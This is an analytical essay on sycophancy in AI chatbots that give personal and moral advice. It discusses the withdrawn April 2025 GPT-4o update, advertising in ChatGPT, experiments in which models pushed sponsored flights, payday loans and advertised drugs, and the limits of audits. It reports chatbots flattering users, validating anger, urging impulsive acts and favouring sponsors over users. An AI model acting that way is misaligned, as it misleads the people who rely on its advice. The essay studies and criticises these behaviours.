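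Participants seldom suspected that the adviser was siding with them. According to the identically titled 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, those who talked to the approving version in the live chats described it as objective about as often as others described the disapproving one. In the experiment that varied the source, people who saw their adviser as more objective were also more influenced by its flattery. Turning to a machine for an impartial opinion may therefore make a user more vulnerable to flattery.

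People can recognise blatant sycophancy when asked about it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues had complained that researchers were measuring sycophancy without studying how people perceive it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated a highly sycophantic chatbot as far more sycophantic than a restrained one. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings for uncritical agreement was wider in moral conversations than in personal ones. But a questionnaire about flattery draws attention to it, which ordinary conversations do not.

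Recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o told to approve of them. Some participants saw a banner throughout saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted it slightly less and thought it slightly less objective, but they were not detectably less sure of being right or more willing to repair the relationship. The banner may still have had a small benefit, since the margin of error allowed for a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation in how sure they were of being right.

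A user who believed the warning should have treated the approval as weak evidence and stayed close to her original view. The participants apparently lowered their opinion of the chatbot but did not discount its approval in this way. Earlier experiments found the same gap between what people say about an adviser and how far they follow it.

### Checks that users can run

The most useful check for sycophancy is to retell the story from the other side. Suppose a chatbot judges 60% of disputes on their merits, gets 80% of those right, and sides with whoever tells the story in the other 40%. A user who starts at even odds and is told she was right should be about 63% confident that she was. She then opens a new conversation and describes the same events as her opponent would. If the chatbot now says the opponent was wrong, it must be judging this dispute on its merits, and her confidence should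 rise to 80%. If it says the opponent was right, it is siding with whoever tells the story, and her confidence should return to 50%.

The woman could write to the chatbot as one of her sisters, who has learned that another sister knew about the transfers and kept quiet. If the chatbot told the woman that silence was kind but tells the sister that she had a right to know, its first answer was worth little. The woman should switch off the chatbot's memory first, so that it does not connect the two accounts. One retelling will often be enough. When Klem and Peters put each pair of stories to the consumer websites three times, 91.4% of the pairs gave the same result every time.

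This check is limited because she writes both accounts. She may give her sister's side in a few flat sentences and her own with all its history, or leave out the same fact from both. Asking the other person for their version would be better, but in her case that would give the secret away.

She could instead hide which party she is by describing "a family in which one of the children has found out about some transfers". Klem and Peters cite research in which how sycophantic the responses were depended on whether a prompt used "I believe" or "they believe". That research concerned factual claims, so the benefit for family disputes is uncertain. Her account may also reveal who she is, since people usually describe their own feelings in more detail than anyone else's. A simpler precaution is to leave out which answer she hopes for.

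Asking the chatbot to be objective helps in some settings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used questions with known answers to test whether versions of an AI system with different personalities wrongly changed their responses. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 59.6% and the most flattering with 8.7%. In personal advice, however, the ELEPHANT study found that some kinds of sycophancy were hard to remove by changing the instructions.

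Asking a chatbot to be harsh is worse than asking it to be objective, because it may then find fault with everyone. If it says "you were wrong" to 90% of people who were wrong and to 70% of people who were right, its criticism raises the chance that a user was wrong only from 50% to 56%. A flatterer's approval is equally weak evidence that the user was right.

### What developers can change

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether changing the written criteria an automated judge uses to grade answers during training could reduce sycophancy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained with criteria emphasising these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than the others. Rewriting the criteria may therefore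 help a little, but the researchers chose these values because they were likely to encourage flattery, so the effect of a typical value is probably smaller. They also propose checking preference data for invalid claims and reweighting the comparisons that contain them, but they did not test this.

Yang and colleagues recommend removing sycophancy from the training data at every stage, including the examples. They also found that reducing one kind of sycophancy may not reduce another. SmolLM3 abandoned a correct answer under pressure 53.4% of the time after learning from examples and 42.6% of the time in its final version, but its score on ELEPHANT fell only from 76.6% to 74.5%. The ELEPHANT paper similarly reports that further training did not easily remove some kinds of sycophancy.

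DeepSeek cleared both parties about half as often on its consumer website as through the API, which suggests that developers can also change a model's behavior a great deal after training. Klem and Peters could not tell what caused the difference, but the websites add instructions and other features that the API lacks. Such additions might also explain why ChatGPT cleared both parties more often on its website.

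An adviser that agrees less often is not necessarily more informative. Suppose a developer trains the flatterer from the opening example to approve a fifth less often of everyone, so that it now approves of 72% of people who were right and 56% of people who were wrong. A test that counts only how often it approves of people who were wrong would show an improvement from 70% to 56%. But the likelihood ratio is still 9 to 7, so its approval still raises the probability that someone was right from 50% to only 56%, and it now criticises 28% of the people who were right instead of 10%. To make its approval more informative, the developer has to raise that ratio, which requires training it to tell who was right.

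## Deployed systems: developers' interests and outside checks

A developer may not want its chatbot to tell people they were wrong. In the experiments on flattery, people rated the approving adviser more highly and said they were more likely to use it again, so a developer could lose customers by making its chatbot franker. This is a conflict of interest, because the developer has a stake in what the user believes or does that could distort the advice.

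### Why sincerity is not enough

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, common sense favours the other. But interests can also distort the opinions of people who mean what they say. Goldman's example is an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. Her reputation depends on testifying strongly in the present case, and she may do so while believing everything she says.

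He also cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

These figures don't show that the company-funded researchers were dishonest, or even wrong. Companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs that already looked promising, or they may have left unfavourable results unpublished. Suppose a company commissions five analyses of one drug and publishes only one, choosing a favourable one if it can. Each analyst is honest and right 80% of the time. At least one favourable analysis is almost certain if the drug is good, but there is also a 67% chance of one if the drug is poor. A reader who starts at even odds should therefore be only about 60% confident in the drug after reading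 the favourable report. If the company had commissioned a single analysis and published it whatever the result, a favourable report would justify 80% confidence.

Developers choose chatbots in a similar way. They train several versions, try them on users and release one. If they pick the version that people return to most often, the released chatbot may flatter people even though nobody at the company intended it to.

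Goldman advises trusting the unbiased expert over the biased one, other things being equal. This helps the woman little, because both of her chatbots come from companies that want her to come back. He adds that a bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to notice than one person's financial interest, and makes it harder to judge how much weight agreement within the field deserves. If every developer gains from pleasing users, chatbots from ten different companies may all be too gentle with the user.

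### Whose interest it is

The company's interests are the most obvious. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's income sources as advertising, consumer subscriptions, services for businesses and fees from developers. Most of these grow when people use ChatGPT more. Investors add pressure because they have valued the company on the expectation that its income will rise.

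Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, has defended paying attention to whether users return, on the grounds that it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. She is partly right, since people return to good doctors. But they also return to flatterers, so a company cannot tell from the number of returning users which kind of adviser it has built.

Fear of lawsuits, by contrast, gives a company a reason to make its chatbot cautious, so the chatbot might tell the woman to see a solicitor. That may be sensible advice, but if the chatbot gives it to everyone who mentions a parent's bank account, she learns little from it about her own case.

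Owners and governments may also care what people believe. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a chatbot might slant its answer to a political question towards a party that had paid the company or the opinions of the company's owners. This is a worry rather than a finding, and it would be hard to investigate because a slanted answer to a disputed question can look just like a reasonable one.

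The system has no financial needs, and if Bell is right that present systems have no mental states, it has no desires either. But training can leave it disposed to give advice that wins approval, which distorts the advice much as a desire for approval would. The woman therefore has the same reason to discount its praise whether or not it wants her approval.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of such a distortion is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

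During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses by combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

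Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some of the expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it behaved, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it chose to rely on the users' approval.

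OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

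OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when users like the model, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

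This account is unusually frank, but the company wrote it about itself. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) confirm its outline, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. They add that the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, stood out partly because users who tried it were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

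The two accounts differ on two points. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an online channel to discuss it. OpenAI also described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the version the company had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors.

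Many of the reporters' sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check them either. Still, the company's version is more favorable to it on both points where the accounts differ, as one would expect of a sincere account by an interested party.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. That October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had added safeguards against flattery but still had a commercial reason to allow it.

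People noticed the flattery in the April update because it was absurd. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. If a chatbot only leaned slightly towards whoever was telling the story, no single user would see an obvious problem. Users in the trial had liked the update, so their approval was no safeguard against flattery.

### Advertising in chatbots

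OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first to logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules. The company labels each ad as sponsored and separates it from the answer. It chooses ads by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and past responses to ads. Advertisers learn only totals, such as how many people clicked. Ads may not appear near sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics", or in accounts that OpenAI thinks belong to children. The company states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

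OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. The company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026, reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion. The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* adds that OpenAI wants more revenue before a possible public share sale and that it began testing business-sponsored agents in September.

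Other companies have made different choices. On his personal website, Chris Ungureanu lists Anthropic as publicly committed to keeping Claude free of ads. He says Meta does not show ads inside its assistant's chats but uses the chats to personalise ads elsewhere. A company that offers an adviser without ads still has an interest in keeping its subscribers, so by choosing one the woman would avoid the conflict created by ads but not the one that produced the GPT-4o update.

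Her question might not count as a sensitive topic under OpenAI's rules, in which case an ad for a care agency or a law firm could appear below the advice. The ad would be labeled, but it would worry her more if it had affected the advice, and she couldn't tell that from the label.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what a user wants over several messages, after which the system runs an auction and places an ad. This is compatible with the promise that answers stay independent of ads, but users have to trust that the two are kept separate.

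Commercial pressure may test that promise. Kommersant's *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*, a Russian newspaper report, describes a study by Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. The study found that advertisers earned $0.52 in sales for each dollar they spent on ChatGPT ads, compared with $3.40 for ads in Google searches. Schulze and Kaiser think OpenAI could earn more by weaving ads into the answers, at the risk of losing users' trust. Doing so would probably not make the answers noticeably worse in other ways. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment, found that instructing models to include ads in their replies lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

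### Whether sponsors can slant advice

Experiments show that models will slant their advice when given a commercial reason to do so. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested put a company's incentives above the user's welfare in a number of situations. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

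*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. In the first experiment, a model played a travel assistant whose instructions mentioned an agreement with certain airlines. It had to help a user choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200–1,500 and another on a similar schedule at $500–700. In a later experiment, the model had instructions to promote three payday lenders, which make high-cost short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress.

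| What the model did | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Did so after the user asked for a neutral comparison table first | 1.0% | 0% |
| Promoted a payday lender to the distressed user | 95.8% | 100% |

The last row counts any reply that mentioned a payday lender. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that this method overstated the figure by less than two percentage points.

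Asking for a table worked for flights because it put the prices side by side, and a traveller needs no expertise to see which is lower. The woman could ask a chatbot to list her options and how each would affect her father, brother and sisters. That might reveal someone the advice had neglected, but she still couldn't tell from the table which option was right.

A study of drug advertising comes closer to her situation. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 medical cases, either alone or just after a clearly labelled advertisement for a real drug. According to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026), the models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time after seeing the ad and 35% of the time without it. If the ads never led a model to reject a drug it would otherwise have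 chosen, they caused about a quarter of the recommendations for advertised drugs that followed them. The models mentioned the ad as a reason in only about 30% of responses.

The ads affected the models' recommendations when several treatments were reasonable, but did not make the models recommend drugs that lacked supporting evidence. A doctor who checked the answers might therefore find nothing wrong with any of them. Similarly, on a moral question that divides sensible people, an interested party could tip the advice towards one defensible answer without producing an identifiable mistake.

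ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that in an earlier version of the study, Google's models shifted most and Anthropic's comparatively little.

All these effects depend on the sponsor's message reaching the model that writes the answer. The researchers put the message there, whereas OpenAI says that its ads do not affect answers. So the experiments show that this could happen in a commercial chatbot, but not that it does. They covered flights, loans, study tools and medicines, and none tested whether a chatbot gives moral advice that suits its maker, for example when someone asks whether it is wrong to let a lonely parent spend all day talking to the chatbot.

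### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that set out how their chatbots should advise people. The versions described here are OpenAI's Model Spec of 2025 and Anthropic's constitution of January 2026.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both say a chatbot should not flatter users. The Model Spec says a chatbot should not change its position merely to agree with the user. The constitution also warns against encouraging people to rely on Claude in ways they would not endorse on reflection. On contested questions, the Model Spec generally calls for a fair account of the main positions, and the constitution tells Claude to be reserved about its own opinions on divisive political issues. Both aim to let users reach their own conclusions, though the constitution also calls for honest assessments that people may not welcome.

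Anthropic's constitution comes closest to the novice–expert problem in its discussion of healthy dependence. It says people may rely on sources they can't check, as they do with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to its reliability. Goldman asked much the same of novices. On disputed moral questions, though, nobody has a track record that could guide this trust, and Anthropic's condition does not supply one.

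The constitution also tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people, except that Claude should consider legal, financial or reputational harm that its own conduct might do to the company. The exception is understandable, but it allows the company's fear of liability to affect what Claude tells the woman about her father's money.

Principles like these are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had trained and released a model whose goals clearly differed from those OpenAI wanted. Tests by Klem and Peters showed that Anthropic's models fall short too. Published principles are more useful to critics, who can cite them against the company, than to a user deciding which adviser to believe.

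### Developers' studies of their own users

Developers hold the records of users' conversations, so most of what outsiders know about how people seek advice from AI comes from developers. In Anthropic's study of how often its users ask for personal guidance, for example, the company chose the categories, and nobody outside it can read the conversations to check how well its classifier sorted them.

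OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the emotional effects of ChatGPT by surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users fared worst on average. MIT Media Lab reports that people who regarded the AI as a friend were also more likely to experience negative effects, but cautions that these correlations do not show that ChatGPT caused the harm.

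These findings are awkward for Anthropic, which makes them more believable. In the example of the five analyses, the drug company published an unfavourable report only when it had no favourable one, so an unfavourable report was very strong evidence that the drug was poor. Anthropic likewise published the example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its mind about a user's text messages. But the studies measure how often people ask for advice and how they feel, not whether the advice was good.

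### Credentials for moral advisers

Goldman's remaining source of evidence is appraisal by people able to rate experts, including formal credentials. He treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers consider basic to the field.

One such credential for moral advisers is the Health Care Ethics Consultation certification (HEC-C), which the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities offers to people who advise hospitals, patients and families. The clinical ethicists Watson and Guidry-Grimes say in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* that the exam tests minimal knowledge, as medical licensing exams do, and that passing it does not correlate strongly with expertise. The certificate may help a hospital rule out an applicant who doesn't know that capable patients can refuse treatment, but it doesn't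 identify the best adviser among those who pass.

They also mention research on psychotherapy, in which minimally trained therapists did as well as professionals with advanced degrees. If that is right, a higher credential does not indicate a better therapist. This should make people cautious about relying on credentials in personal advice, which is more like therapy than surgery.

A chatbot could presumably pass an exam of minimal knowledge, since 2026 models can list most of the considerations that professional philosophers raise. If nearly every chatbot passed, the certificate would give the woman almost no help in deciding which of her chatbots to believe.

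Watson and Guidry-Grimes put more hope in feedback, but only if it comes from suitable people at the right time, doesn't favour any group of respondents, arrives regularly enough to cover varied cases, and covers the full range of an ethicist's skills. They warn against relying on praise and satisfaction surveys. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button gathers feedback on varied cases more regularly than any hospital could, but it fails the first two conditions. The woman would click it minutes after reading the advice, before she knew how her sisters had taken the news, and nobody would ask her father.

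### What outside evaluators examine

Outsiders have begun to check what deployed chatbots do, mostly on matters other than morality. In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at noticing mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that emerged over long conversations. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees ads on the cheaper plans. Academic tests of moral judgement come closest to auditing moral advice, and they mostly compare chatbots' answers with other people's opinions.

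Auditing a company's safety procedures would not fill this gap. Until the GPT-4o update, the tests that could stop a launch at OpenAI mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI ran all these tests on the April version and still have missed the flattery, because none of them measured it.

Companies' own measurements can also miss whether a system serves its users. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for AI travel agents, notes that platforms compare product versions by whether customers book. A message that steers a traveller to a worse trip with a higher commission can score as well as one that finds a better trip. *TourMart* says no company publishes a measure of whether its recommendations leave users better off.

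An auditor could still learn a good deal without deciding any moral question. With access to the company's systems, they could check whether the model that writes the answers ever receives the ads, how much weight training gives to users' approval, and whether the company chose the current version because people returned to it more often. They could also submit each side's version of the same disputes. The results would help the woman discount an adviser's praise or reject a compromised adviser, but they would not tell her which of two uncompromised advisers was right about her brother.

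### Who vouches for the appraisers

If a novice relies on an appraiser to identify experts, someone has to show that the appraiser is competent, and then someone has to vouch for that person. Goldman thought a track record could end this chain. Once novices have seen an astronomer predict eclipses correctly, they can reasonably trust her judgment of other astronomers, and then trust the students she has trained.

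Part of a chatbot audit can rest on the auditor's track record. Others can inspect the system to check a claim that ads reach the model, so an auditor who makes such claims can build up a record of being right. An auditor who certified that a chatbot had good moral judgement would have no such record, and neither would whoever certified the auditor. Adding more appraisers does not help, because the last one would still need a moral track record that nobody has.

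An unverified appraiser's approval still gives a novice some evidence about an adviser. Suppose a competent appraiser would approve 90% of good advisers and 20% of bad ones, while an incompetent one would approve everybody. A novice who starts at even odds and is certain that the appraiser is competent should be 82% confident in an approved adviser. If she is only 60% sure of the appraiser's competence, she should be 64% confident in the adviser. If a second person's word raised her trust in the appraiser to 80%, her confidence in the adviser should rise to 72%, but she would then need a reason to believe the second person.

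Even checks on plain facts can go wrong unnoticed. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the sponsorship experiments from the published description, they made the model that marked the answers stop too early, so it failed to return verdicts. They measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%. They found the fault only because they had a published figure for comparison. An evaluator of moral advice who made a similar mistake would usually have nothing to compare the result with. Maier and colleagues' final marker was also GPT-4o, one of the models under test, though they kept the verdicts of two other models as a check.

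Appraisers have interests too. An auditor paid by a developer is in much the same position as Goldman's defence witness, who needs to be hired again. If the developer can choose among several auditors or decide which reports to publish, it can select the most favourable appraisal, as the drug company did with its five analyses. A novice would need to know who paid for the audit, who chose the auditor, and whether the company could have withheld a bad report.
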